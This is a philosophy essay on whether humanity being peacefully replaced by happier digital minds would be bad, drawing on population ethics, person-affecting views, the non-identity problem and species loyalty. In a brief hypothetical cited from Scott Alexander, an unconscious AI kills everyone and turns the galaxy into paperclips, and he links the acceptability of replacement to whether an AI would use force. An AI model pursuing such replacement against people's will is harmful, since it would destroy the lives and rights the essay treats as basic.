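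Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. A soldier who died to free her country might have achieved her purpose once the people around her were free, and extinction centuries later would not undo that. Or her sacrifice might continue to bring benefits for as long as people are born into freedom, in which case extinction would cut those benefits short. The argument depends on something like the second reading, and it isn't obvious that the soldier would have agreed with it.

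Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that there are important "existential benefits", the supposed benefits of coming into existence. People who fall ill while the vaccine goes to waste lose something, but nobody goes without if the people who would have needed it are never born. To say that the tester's sacrifice still did less good in that case than it might have, we seem to have to count existence itself as a good that those people missed. Narrow person-affecting views don't count it, so critics who hold one can't easily use this argument.

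It is also unclear whether we can wrong the dead at all. Epicurus thought that death is nothing to us, because we aren't there to experience it. Handfield replies that death can deprive us of good things even if we aren't there to notice. But his reply concerns people who would otherwise have gone on living, and we can't take further years from someone who died in 1916.

The usual answer is that later events can affect how well a life went. If a woman spent forty years building a school and it closed the week after her funeral, we might say her life was less successful than she believed. Her lifetime well-being might be 78 instead of 80, although she never felt the difference. The closure would then count as a harm to her on the comparative account. Scheffler's point that people care about more than their own experiences makes this answer easier to believe, but someone who thinks only experiences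 can be good or bad for a person will reject it.

Even if we can harm the dead, most of them may have little at stake. Handfield remarks that if people gave up philosophy shortly after his death, this would threaten his own projects much more than those of Plato, who has had readers for more than two thousand years. The recently dead would have the strongest complaints, because their work had hardly begun to produce results.

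Replacement might also give the dead much of what they wanted. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote that if humanity died out, everyone who had ever lived would die a second death, because it would be as if they had never lived. In REPLACE, digital minds could remember the dead and keep benefiting from the work of past scientists, and they might value the freedom that past rebels died for. A mother who went hungry so that her family line would survive is a harder case. Very few of the dead imagined digital minds, so we can mostly only guess what they would have thought of such heirs.

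The wishes of the dead can't bind us without limit. Many of our ancestors suffered so that their descendants could keep a particular religion, and most people don't think that someone who loses her faith wrongs them. Perhaps we owe the dead gratitude and some care for what they left us, but it would take a stronger argument to show that we owe it to them to have more children.

### If the last generation is content

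How much replacement would harm the living depends on what they want, and that could change. Suppose replacement took two hundred years, with each generation smaller than the last and most people growing up with digital friends and relatives. Suppose also that the last million humans thought of digital minds as family, did not want human children, and had chosen work they could finish or happily hand over. It would be hard to find anyone among them whom replacement had made worse off.

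One could argue that living and past people were worse off without knowing it, because the value of what they did depended on later humans. But this would be true only of activities that needed later humans in particular. It is hard to believe that friendship, or music played for friends, depends on later humans for its value, and only slightly easier to believe this of a novel that digital minds will enjoy for centuries.

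The objection is therefore strongest against a replacement that happened soon. Most people alive today grew up expecting humanity to continue, and many want grandchildren. If they would mind being the last, anyone who holds a narrow person-affecting view has to oppose replacement for their sake. As those people died and were succeeded by people who minded less, the objection would weaken and might eventually disappear.

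Locating the harm in the last generation's distress is also odd. Scheffler points out that when the thought of an event after our deaths upsets us, we care mainly about the event, not about being upset. People in an infertile world would not think that their own low mood was the problem. They might accept an offer to cheer them up, but they would still say that there ought to be children.

An objection based only on harm to the living can also become an argument for extinction. Glover's infertility drug leaves the last generation better off than it would otherwise have been. If the effect on living people were the only objection to ending humanity, this benefit would be a reason to use the drug.

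## The objection that something of value is lost though nobody is harmed

Even if someone cured their low mood, people in Scheffler's infertile world would still think there ought to be children. Several philosophers take that thought at face value and hold that the end of humanity would be a loss even if it were bad for nobody, living, dead or unborn.

This contradicts the slogan that what is bad must be bad for someone, but is compatible with neutrality. You can think it bad for humanity to end without thinking that each extra happy person makes the world better, just as you can want tigers to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible. In the standard case, such views rank CONTINUE above EMPTY without counting any of the 800 billion units of well-being that later humans would have. Where they rank REPLACE depends on whether digital minds could carry on whatever made humanity worth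 keeping.

### Humanity as valuable in itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which Frick favours, is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that the fitting response is to try to sustain it. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, explains this idea by comparing humanity to a natural wonder, a great work of art or a culture, and says that anyone who responds properly to the value of such a thing will be disposed to preserve it.

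Finneron-Burns distinguishes the two reasons with an argument from Frick's paper. Suppose many trillions of happy people could either all live at once, after which humanity would end, or live one generation after another over a very long time. If only the number of happy lives matters, neither history is worse. Frick wants a reason to prolong humanity that isn't also a reason to increase its population at any one time. He points out that we can cherish, protect or savour a thing without wanting more things like it. So in the standard case, he could see a strong reason for later humans to exist but no reason to prefer 20 billion of them to 10 billion.

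Finneron-Burns finds a gap in this argument. There is only one humanity, so nobody could want more of it. If the argument is about individual humans instead, we could value them properly without creating any more, and humanity would then die out. We can preserve the Great Sphinx of Giza without building a second one, but people die. Preserving humanity is more like preserving a forest, where we have to keep planting trees even if we don't want a second forest.

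The forest analogy seems to amend person-affecting ethics without undermining it, because a reason to keep planting trees isn't a reason to plant as many as the land will hold. It leaves open how many trees make a forest. Finneron-Burns imagines a catastrophe that leaves just enough people to feed themselves and reproduce, but too few to rebuild anything. The species would survive, but she doubts that this would satisfy people who worry about extinction.

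Digital minds might have the same final value as humanity. Frick lists what is special about humanity: its capacities for language and rational thought, its sensitivity to moral reasons, its art, music and science, and its sense of history. The digital minds in REPLACE could have all of these. But a thing can be valuable because of its qualities without being replaceable by anything else that has them. A fine copy of a burnt painting has the same colours and composition, and most people would still mourn the original. If humanity is like the painting, digital minds are at best a copy. They might still carry on humanity's value if it is like the forest, where new trees can replace old ones.

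### What "humanity" refers to

Whether something of value is lost depends partly on what we mean by "humanity". If it is a species, it ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. Finneron-Burns thinks few people mean only this. She imagines a virus that removes everyone's ability to reason, so that humans live on but can't make art or scientific discoveries, or use complex language. If humanity has ended in that case, it must consist at least partly of capacities like these.

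Capacities don't seem to be enough either. Frick describes a world in which each generation starts from scratch, with no knowledge that any earlier one existed. These people could be as clever as we are, but he thinks that much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone. What they lack is a continuing culture. The three meanings give different answers about who survives:

| | Species | Capacities | Continuing culture |
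|---|---|---|---|
| A virus destroys everyone's ability to reason | Survives | End | Ends |
| Every generation starts from scratch | Survives | Survive | Ends |
| Digital minds who grew up among humans replace them | Ends | Survive | Survives |
| Digital minds with no knowledge of humans replace them | Ends | Survive | Ends |

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, philosophers who work on threats to humanity's survival, use the word "humanity" broadly. Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Ord says that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, his definition should include them. On either definition, humanity could survive in REPLACE.

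Finneron-Burns disagrees. She defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity ends if machines replace us, even if they can do everything we can, or if humans survive but all live in misery. She accepts that this makes intelligent life continuing without humans no better than human extinction. REPLACE and EMPTY then rank equally, which is hard to believe if the successors are conscious and flourishing. But someone could agree that both futures lose humanity and still prefer REPLACE for the successors' sake.

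She also admits that anyone who insists on human bodies must explain why they matter, apart from what humans can do with them. She suggests that they matter to us because we feel a kinship with our own kind, an idea she takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams.

### Keeping what we already have

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason to resist replacing valuable things, even with better ones. As Handfield describes Cohen's conservatism, we should try to conserve particular valuable things, and not just the amount of value they contain. A town might reasonably refuse to swap its medieval church for a slightly finer one. If humanity is also a valuable particular, the successors' 90 against our 80 doesn't settle whether they should replace us, and Shiller's argument for replacement is incomplete.

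Scheffler thinks valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. On his account, we care about humanity's future partly because it would preserve a way of life we are attached to. He also thinks humanity is valuable in itself, and that this gives us reasons to continue the chain of generations regardless of our attachments.

Peaceful replacement may not destroy anything a conservative wants to keep. Nobody dies early, and later humans don't exist yet, so there is nothing of theirs to conserve. Handfield suggests that a conservative might value cultural practices, languages, artefacts and our biology. Digital minds could speak Welsh, keep up the festivals and look after the paintings. They wouldn't have human biology themselves, but they might look after a small human population, which Shiller thinks would be enough to preserve the species.

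Handfield imagines a meteorite that will kill everyone and destroy every human artefact. We could arrange for the contents of the Uffizi Gallery in Florence to survive for some time afterwards, but only if one person suffered a painful kick in the shins. He doubts that saving the paintings would be worth the kick. If he is right, our culture would keep very little of its value on an empty planet but most of it if we left it to digital minds who enjoyed it.

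Cohen accepted that other considerations can outweigh the reason to conserve. Handfield also mentions two versions of the idea, that we might want to keep certain things because they are ours or because they already exist. These would apply differently to replacement. The second would also protect digital minds once they existed, so someone who had opposed replacement on that ground might later oppose undoing it.

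### Unfinished business

How long a species lasts may not matter in itself. Handfield compares two possible histories of humanity. In one, a population the size of New York's lasts for a short time, and in the other, a population the size of Swindon's lasts for much longer. Each life in one history matches an equally good life in the other, and neither history ends horribly. He sees no reason to prefer the longer one. He grants that Haydn's long life might be better than Mozart's short one even if both achieved the same amount, but he follows Lenman in denying that a species can die young in the way a person can, since whether today counts as humanity's childhood or its old age depends on when humanity ends.

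Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, argues that history can have a shape because people are partway through long-term endeavours. The idea comes from Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, with such endeavours incomplete. Bennett didn't think the happiness of possible people gives us a reason to create them. He regarded his wish for the story to go on as a personal preference, much as Narveson had called a preference for a populated universe a matter of taste. Knutzen thinks there may be a reason behind Bennett's wish that other people ought to find convincing.

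Knutzen distinguishes projects worth completing, which have what he calls progress-value, from projects worth continuing, which have perpetuation-value. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and we can get closer to it. Knutzen assumes that art has no such goal. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. It would be good for people to go on making art, but there is nothing to finish. Knutzen therefore bases the case for completing humanity's unfinished projects on progress-value.

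Some of our most important goals give us no reason to continue the species. Feeding everyone is more urgent than launching another space probe, but it isn't a reason for there to be more people. Knutzen thinks the search for intelligent beings on other planets might give us a reason to continue the species.

Knutzen thinks that these projects have value beyond making people better off. Even if scientific progress left everyone's well-being unchanged, he would find a future in which people discovered a unified theory of physical forces more meaningful than one in which they didn't. A critic might compare this to organising a long chain of people to hold up lights in a pattern that would look beautiful from space but that nobody will ever see, which seems pointless. Knutzen has some sympathy with this worry, but answers that science aims at something worth having, and that people can take part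 in it and identify with it. He acknowledges that someone who thinks only well-being matters won't accept this answer.

Handfield objects to valuing progress for its own sake, because it wouldn't be better for people to discover the chemical elements slowly just to make the progress last longer. This objection doesn't count against Knutzen, who values reaching the goal rather than spending a long time on the way.

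Digital minds could probably finish much of our unfinished business. Knutzen compares science to a relay race lasting many lifetimes, in which every runner shares in the team's win. He has human runners in mind and says it doesn't matter which humans they are, but his argument gives no obvious reason why they must be human. If digital minds took over our experiments and pursued the same questions, they would be runners on the same team. If they were better at science than we are, unfinished business would be a reason to prefer REPLACE to CONTINUE.

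Successors who knew nothing of us and started physics again from the beginning, however, would not be continuing our project. Handfield similarly thinks that later people, who needn't belong to our species, can make our own lives go better by continuing our projects only if there is some cultural continuity between us. If distant, unrelated aliens happened to achieve what we had hoped our descendants would, our lives would not go any better. And if the goal of science is to understand nature, machines that produced correct equations without understanding anything would not have reached it.

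### Rational activity and the other traits successors would need

A simpler explanation of why extinction would be bad is that it would end rational activity. Owen Clifton of Queen's University examines this idea in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* (2025) as a possible alternative to the utilitarian view, which has trouble explaining why losing a utopian future would be terrible but losing a dystopian one would not. If a utopia had 10 billion people with 80 units of well-being each, it would contain 800 billion units. A dystopia of a trillion people with 1 unit each would contain a trillion, so the utilitarian view would count it as the greater loss.

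Clifton concludes, with regret, that the alternative faces similar objections in a stronger form. Narveson's slogan applies to it almost word for word, since we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people. Teaching a child to think is good for the child, but few of us would have a child to add another thinker to the world. The problem about dystopia also seems to return, since a prison state could contain plenty of reasoning, both by guards and by prisoners planning to escape.

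Rational activity would survive replacement more easily than the other things people might value, and digital minds might do far more of it than we do. It might survive even if they were unconscious, provided that reasoning does not require experience. In that case, if only rational activity mattered, a world where machines proved theorems and nobody felt anything would have kept everything of value. Most people who want humanity to continue would find this absurd, so they presumably value something beyond reasoning.

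Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), a blog post by Scott Alexander, has a longer list of what successors would need. Alexander starts with two stories. In the happier one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember us fondly. They have political squabbles and build monuments, and they make art that we would understand no better than a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips, along with all the records of human history. He expects the default to fall somewhere in between, and thinks that whether it would be acceptable depends on the details:

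- **Consciousness.** Losing it forever might be a total loss. Alexander hopes that anything clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious, but he sees no guarantee of it.
- **Individuality.** He would be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals. Many copies of one model working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation.
- **Art, science, philosophy and curiosity.** Almost any goal requires some physics, but not music. If art comes mostly from a drive to impress others, and music is a by-product of how human brains work, then minds built ruthlessly for a single purpose might have neither.

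Some of the capacities Frick admires in humanity might therefore survive without the others. Successors could finish our science but have no interest in string quartets, which would meet the concern in Knutzen's argument much better than the one in Frick's.

Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a human and a chess program together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He expects any similar period for human and AI minds to end before we have the technology to merge them. If so, people who value something specifically human can't count on merging with AI to preserve it.

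### Loyalty to our own kind

Someone might prefer CONTINUE even if the successors had everything on Alexander's list. Bernard Williams gives a way to defend this preference without claiming that humans are better than anything else. In *The Human Prejudice* (2006), he argues that the universe has no point of view, so nothing is important or unimportant to it. People who find human life absurd because we are so small are confused, he thinks, because there is no test of cosmic significance for us to fail. When we give human beings special weight, we need only mean that they are more important to us.

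The usual complaint is that this is a prejudice, which critics such as Peter Singer call speciesism, and that "she's one of us" is no better a reason than "he's white". Williams replies that racists who had to justify themselves rarely relied on race alone, but invented further reasons, such as the supposed stupidity of the people they mistreated. He thinks "It's a human being" is a reason that needs no such support. If we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how self-aware or rational they are.

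Singer would base our concern on traits like self-awareness rather than on being human. Williams asks why those traits should matter if being human doesn't. One could answer that the world is better with self-aware beings in it, but Williams thinks this brings back the cosmic point of view. He would ask the same of anyone who thought that rational activity made the world better, whoever engaged in it.

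Williams then imagines the arrival of benevolent and reasonable aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much attachment to one's own species or culture causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, and others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". He thinks the resisters are appealing to loyalty to their species, and that this is an ethical idea we already have. We seldom need to spell it out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to a rival loyalty.

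Williams was writing mainly about how we treat other animals, but Finneron-Burns extends the idea to replacement. It makes no difference to the cosmos whether humans or robots make the discoveries and write the symphonies, but it may matter to us that humans do.

According to *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, Julian Savulescu replies that speciesism is more like racism and sexism than Williams allows, that membership of a species is arbitrary, and that Williams's argument relies on the disputable theory that our reasons depend on what we already care about. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, argues that a person can deny that humans matter more without adopting the point of view of the universe, because this denial is also a human judgement. The question is then which group loyalties are acceptable.

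This last reply seems right. Williams shows that loyalty to humans needn't rest on a mistake about the cosmos, but many bad loyalties don't rest on one either. He allows that people can argue about the merits of group loyalty, and observes that many disapprove of it in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. Humans would be the dominant group at the start of a replacement and a small minority by the end.

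Unlike non-human animals, digital minds could also argue with us. If one of them asked why later humans should exist instead of its own kind, "because they're human" would explain our preference without giving the digital mind any reason to share it. It could be loyal to digital minds in the same way. Loyalty would then favour CONTINUE for us and REPLACE for the successors, and if Williams is right about the cosmos, there is no further standpoint from which to judge either side correct.

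Alexander considers a more hostile fleet of aliens, conscious and more advanced than we are, who plan to kill us and take the Earth's resources. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, reportedly called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, but Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans here. He adds that it would be strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. He concludes that the basic rights to life, liberty and property are what matter in such cases, and that he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't want to replace us by force. His objection therefore doesn't apply to peaceful replacement, though Williams's still does.

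People's loyalties could still change. In a lecture summary reproduced in Man Without Qualities' *Bernard Williams* (2013), Williams says we should argue from what we care about and consider "who might belong with 'us'". If the last humans thought of digital minds as family, those minds might come to belong with us. Someone loyal to the people she grew up with might find this natural, though it could never be accepted by anyone whose loyalty is to *Homo sapiens* in particular.

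### How much the extra value could weigh

Frick, Scheffler and others who find value in humanity beyond the well-being of its members have to say how much of this extra value there is. Fanciullo argues that they can't do this in a principled way. Suppose 10 billion later humans will each have a life that is either barely worth living, at +1, or not quite worth living, at −1. He presumes that everyone would prefer this future to extinction if all the lives are at +1, and thinks that even the defenders of extra value would prefer extinction if all are at −1.

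Five billion good lives and 5 billion bad ones would add up to zero, and turning one good life into a bad one would lower the total to −2. If continuing is then no longer better than extinction, humanity's extra value is at most 2 units, far less than its defenders had in mind. If continuing is still better, it must stop being better at some point as more good lives turn bad. With an extra value of 2 billion units, that point would be 6 billion bad lives and 4 billion good ones, and with 4 billion units, 7 billion and 3 billion. Fanciullo thinks any choice of that point would be arbitrary.

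A defender might say that some of these futures are neither better nor worse than extinction, nor exactly as good. Perhaps neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, yet they weren't equals either, since one more good paper wouldn't have put Einstein ahead. Fanciullo answers that at some point the bad lives would still make the future worse than extinction, and that defenders couldn't say where that point was.

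He admits that none of this proves the views false, and other views face the same difficulty. People who value both honesty and kindness can't say exactly how much hurt a lie must prevent before they should tell it, but few of them conclude that only one of the two matters. Fanciullo prefers to count only the welfare of future lives. Someone who accepts neutrality can't agree with him, because on his view happy lives are a reason to keep humanity going.

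In *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025), Fanciullo distinguishes "outright" views from "conditional" ones, on which humanity has its extra value only if some condition holds, such as future lives being worth living overall. He now thinks many conditional views can avoid the earlier objections entirely, though he sketches another challenge for them.

The weight given to this lost value matters a great deal in judging replacement if good new lives also count. On the total view, REPLACE contains 100 billion more units of well-being than CONTINUE, so CONTINUE is better only if the extra value that disappears with humans is worth more than 100 billion units. With 100 billion successors at 90 each, that threshold rises to 8,200 billion. If neutrality is true, the well-being of later humans and digital minds doesn't count for either option, and even a small loss of value might favour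 CONTINUE. That assumes that neutral lives can't cancel out a loss, which Broome's complaint about greediness calls into question.

### Ending at a good point

Handfield argues that a death harms someone only if she could otherwise have had a better life, so a death that completes the best life still open to her arguably deprives her of nothing. He suggests the same for a species. Humanity will end eventually whatever we do, so the alternative to extinction now is a later extinction, which may be no better.

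If human achievement reached a peak and then declined, continuing past that point might even make humanity's history worse as a whole. Handfield quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka on a similar case, Muhammad Ali's career. Ali's last fights, against Larry Holmes and Trevor Berbick, would have been a triumph for many other boxers, but he had been so much better in his prime that many people think his career would have been better without them.

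This doesn't make replacement harmless to humanity in the standard case, where 10 billion more humans would live as well as we do and nothing suggests a decline. It is a better argument for replacing humanity later, when we have done most of what we can do. Knutzen accepts that if humanity ever finished its important business, extinction would no longer be bad for that reason, though it could still be bad for others. For Frick or Cohen, reaching a peak would change less, because we still want to preserve a painting after it is finished.

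The values differ in what they require of digital minds:

| Value claimed | Does it survive replacement? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Final value of humanity | Perhaps | Digital minds could have the capacities that make humanity special, but they might be only a copy of something irreplaceable |
| Humans who reason, have a culture and flourish | No | This value requires human bodies |
| Particular things we already have | In part | Digital minds could keep our languages, customs and art, but not our biology |
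| A way of life we want to last | Largely, if they grow up in our culture | People can hand down a way of life to other kinds of mind, though it may change a great deal |
| Unfinished projects | Yes, if they take up our projects | They could reach the same goals, perhaps sooner, but would need to understand what they found |
| Rational activity | Yes | Anything that reasons will do, possibly even without consciousness |
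| Consciousness, individuality, art and curiosity | Only if they have these traits | None of them is certain to come with intelligence |
| Loyalty to humans | No, unless digital minds come to belong with "us" | The loyalty is to a group, and nobody outside the group can take its place |

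## Whether an outcome can be worse when it is worse for no one

If humanity has a value of its own, or if happier successors are worth having in our place, then one outcome can be worse than another without being worse for anyone. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and much of the dispute about peaceful replacement is about whether that is true.

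Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, considers this question using a case close to EMPTY. Suppose we discover a way to live for a thousand years that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of us dies. A strict person-affecting view implies that nothing has gone wrong. Parfit thinks this view is deeply mistaken, but he grants that the mistake isn't obvious, since it is natural to wonder how something could be bad without being bad for somebody. He therefore starts with easier cases, in which the number of future people is fixed and only their identities vary.

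### The non-identity problem

If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would not have been you. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, points out that any policy that changes whom people marry, or when they have children, changes who will exist. A century or two after a large policy is adopted, everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it. He asks how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

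In Derek Parfit's best-known case, Depletion, a community must choose whether to use up or conserve its resources. Using them up makes life slightly better for the next two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But the people living in those later centuries would never have existed if the community had chosen to conserve, and their lives are worth living. Depletion is therefore worse for none of them, so a strict person-affecting view gives no grounds for objecting to it.

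A choice between two sets of successors can have the same structure. Suppose engineers can build 10 billion digital minds with well-being of 90 each or, by skipping most of the testing, 10 billion different minds with well-being of 10 each. Skipping most of the testing would also save enough money to raise each living human from 80 to 81. The minds at 10 would have lost nothing, since full testing would have led to other minds being built instead. On a strict person-affecting view, it is better to skip most of the testing, because 8 billion people gain a little and nobody loses, even though the successors would have 800 billion fewer units of well-being in total.

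Digital minds might sometimes avoid the non-identity problem. Parfit traces the problem to superficial facts about human reproduction, and a mind that doesn't grow from an egg and a sperm could perhaps start life in different years and still be the same mind. If both teams of engineers would run the same program and differ only in how they treat it, the careless team would make the resulting minds worse off in the ordinary sense. But if the two plans produced minds with different memories and characters, it would be hard to call them the same individuals.

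One might say instead that the careless engineers violate their successors' right to a decent start. Parfit answers a similar suggestion with a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother was 14 when she had him. The man was protesting against a politician who had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. He wrote that his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thinks such a man could waive his right to a good start, but that it would still have been better if his mother had waited and had a different child. Successors at 10 might waive their rights too, especially if the engineers had designed them to be easily pleased.

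Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would ever live in two outcomes, the outcome whose people are worse off is worse. This principle counts against the careless plan. It also implies that CONTINUE is worse than REPLACE, which has equally many individuals and better lives. An opponent of replacement who uses the principle against person-affecting ethics can't ignore it here. She would have to add that something else, such as the value of humanity, outweighs the better lives in REPLACE.

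Parfit thinks it makes no moral difference whether a worse outcome is worse for anyone in particular, though some people think this matters at least a little. He imagines two medical programmes, with only enough money for one. The first tests pregnant women and cures 1,000 children a year of a disability. The second tests women before they conceive and advises some to wait two months, so that 1,000 healthy children are born instead of 1,000 different children with the same disability. Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, while cancelling the second would be worse for none, but Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. If he is right, the careless engineers do just as badly as if they had taken 80 units from each of 10 billion existing minds.

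David Boonin makes a different reply, which Parfit discusses at length. Boonin agrees that such choices can make things go much worse, but denies that they are wrong if they are worse for no one. Most of us think it isn't wrong to keep money that would have saved a distant child's life, even though giving it away would be better. Similarly, Boonin says, it may not be wrong to have a less healthy child instead of a different, healthier one. He admits it is harder to believe that an energy policy isn't wrong when it makes us slightly richer and kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later, even if those people owe their existence to the policy.

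Parfit replies that the comparison with charity confuses two issues. Giving money away is a sacrifice, which morality may not demand. But we can imagine that the better option requires no sacrifice from anyone, and then it is hard to see what could excuse choosing the worse one. Boonin's position also gives up half of the person-affecting view, the claim that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for no one. Someone who adopts Boonin's position can still argue that replacing humanity wrongs nobody and is permissible, but can't use that claim to deny that the result is worse.

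### Whether never existing can be bad for someone

Elliott Thornley, posting as EJT (2024), in *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, reduces the usual defence of these views to two claims:

1. One outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for some person.
2. Existing can't be better or worse for a person than not existing.

The second claim rests on Broome's argument that if a woman had never existed, there would be no one for that to be worse for. Together, the two claims imply that creating a happy person doesn't make the world better.

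If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, then creating a miserable person doesn't make the outcome worse. Parfit imagines that Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. It would clearly be worse if Sam existed, but not because never existing would have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam to benefit. Parfit's explanation is that Sam's suffering is bad in itself, so it doesn't have to be worse than some other state to be bad.

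If harms can be intrinsic in this way, benefits can too. A happy life is good for the person who has it, even though she would not have been worse off without it. Parfit thinks it is implausible to accept that coming into existence can be bad for people but deny that it can be good for them. At most, harms might weigh more than benefits. Following McMahan, he calls these goods existential benefits. His wide principle counts them along with all other benefits.

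A defender of the asymmetry could accept existential benefits and still say, as Narveson would, that nobody has a complaint if we don't confer them. Parfit admits that this idea has considerable force, but replies that morality is about more than avoiding complaints, since we can also give people reasons to be grateful to us, and we can't do that by doing nothing. He said he would return to the subject, but died the day after he submitted the unfinished paper.

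In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) argue that merely possible people can have claims on us. They mainly target Finneron-Burns's contractualist case for harmless extinction. She argues that we wrong someone only by failing to take her interests into account, and that a person who never exists has no burdens for us to consider. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people's interests include benefits as well as burdens. When we choose extinction, we ignore the interests of the people who would exist in the alternative outcome and be glad to exist. Those people's reasons count against a principle that permits extinction, so the argument doesn't rely on claims made on behalf of people who don't exist.

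Finneron-Burns also argues that existence is a precondition of having interests, not an interest itself. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the interest is in the kind of life someone would have. We can wrong a person by creating her with a dreadful life, even though existence was a precondition of her interest in avoiding it. So we can't conclude from the precondition alone that we never wrong anyone by withholding a good life.

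If possible people have claims, though, Finneron-Burns warns that even everyday activities would become impermissible. Having lunch at one o'clock instead of two could prevent somebody's conception. Beard and Kaczmarek think this would follow if never existing were as bad as having a neutral life, but on their account it isn't. They treat claims to existential benefits as a separate kind that may have lower priority than the claims of people who exist anyway, which would make it permissible to have lunch at either time.

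This answer would still leave a vast number of weak claims, with no way to decide between them when they conflict only with each other. The standard case is such a conflict, because the living are equally well off whatever happens. The 10 billion later humans in CONTINUE would have claims to lives at 80, and the 10 billion digital minds in REPLACE would have claims to lives at 90. Both groups could object to EMPTY, but if claims depend only on how good a life would be, the minds have the stronger ones. Beard and Kaczmarek write about human extinction, but nothing in their argument limits such claims to humans.

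They don't think they can force anyone to accept their view. They call the position that merely possible people have no claims legitimate, and say only that contractualists are free to take a different one.

### Two arguments that begin with the living

The philosopher Tomi Francis has two arguments, both reported in the post by EJT, that don't require existence to benefit anyone. One of them uses a hundred existing people at 40 and ten billion possible people, but it works as well with the figures of the standard case. We need one extra future, SHARED, in which both the living and the digital minds have 81:

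| | 8 billion living humans | 10 billion digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| EMPTY | 80 each | never exist |
| SHARED | 81 each | 81 each |
| REPLACE | 80 each | 90 each |

SHARED seems better than EMPTY, because everyone alive gains and the newcomers have good lives. REPLACE seems better than SHARED, because the living lose 8 billion units and the minds gain 90 billion. If both comparisons are right, REPLACE is better than EMPTY, although it is no better for any living person. The same reasoning would show that CONTINUE is better than EMPTY.

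A person-affecting reply is that SHARED is better than EMPTY when those are the only options, but not when REPLACE is also available, because SHARED then does the minds an injustice by leaving them worse off than they could have been. Thornley doubts that this is much of an injustice. If you could give a stranger nothing, £10 or £11, and you gave him £10, you would have harmed him only in a technical sense. It would be odd to prefer EMPTY for the minds' sake, since they would then have no lives and the living would be worse off too.

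Francis's other argument concerns who comes to exist. Adam is alive, and we can create either Eve or Steve:

| | Adam | Eve | Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99 | 100 | never exists |
| E | 100 | 99 | never exists |
| F | 99 | never exists | 1 |

D and E are equally good, since they differ only in that Adam's and Eve's levels are swapped. E is better than F, because Adam is better off in E and Eve's life there is much better than Steve's in F. So D is better than F, even though Adam has 99 in both and Eve and Steve each exist in only one of the two.

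A small change turns this into an argument for replacement. Let Adam be a living human, Eve a digital mind and Steve a human child. In D, Adam has a welfare of 80 and Eve has 90. In E, Adam has 90 and Eve has 80. In F, Adam and Steve both have 80. E is better than F, since Adam gains 10 and the newcomer does equally well. D is as good as E, so D is better than F. Someone with a special loyalty to humans can deny that D is as good as E, but a person-affecting view gives no reason to deny it.

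### Broome's objection that neutrality is greedy

Broome's example of the child at 5 or 6 shows that adding someone with a good life can't leave the world exactly as good as before. The natural alternative for a defender of neutrality is to call the two worlds incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Broome objects that this kind of incomparability can cancel out a real loss to people who already exist.

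Consider two versions of replacement in which the same individuals exist. In MILD, the living and the digital minds have 80 units each. In HARMFUL, the living have 70 each and the minds have 90. Moving from MILD to HARMFUL, the living lose 80 billion units in total and the minds gain 100 billion, so let us suppose that HARMFUL is better than MILD. By neutrality, MILD is not worse than EMPTY, because it only adds good lives. If HARMFUL were worse than EMPTY, then MILD, which is worse than HARMFUL, would also be worse than EMPTY, contradicting neutrality. HARMFUL is therefore not worse than EMPTY, even though every living person has 10 fewer units than in EMPTY.

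The same reasoning allows a much larger loss. Neutrality also implies that adding 10 billion minds at 1 does not make the world worse. In a second future, the minds have 90 and the living have zero. Compared with the first, the living lose 640 billion units and the minds gain 890 billion, so the second future is also not worse than EMPTY. Adding the minds was supposed to be neutral, yet here it offsets the loss of everything that made the lives of the living worth living.

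If exchanging later humans at 80 for digital minds at 80 is also neutral, then neither MILD nor HARMFUL is worse than CONTINUE. Someone who objects to replacement because it harms the living would then lose that objection once the successors were happy enough. Narrow comparativists avoid this result because they count only the living when they compare HARMFUL with CONTINUE. But they must then say that MILD is worse than HARMFUL and HARMFUL is worse than CONTINUE, yet MILD is not worse than CONTINUE.

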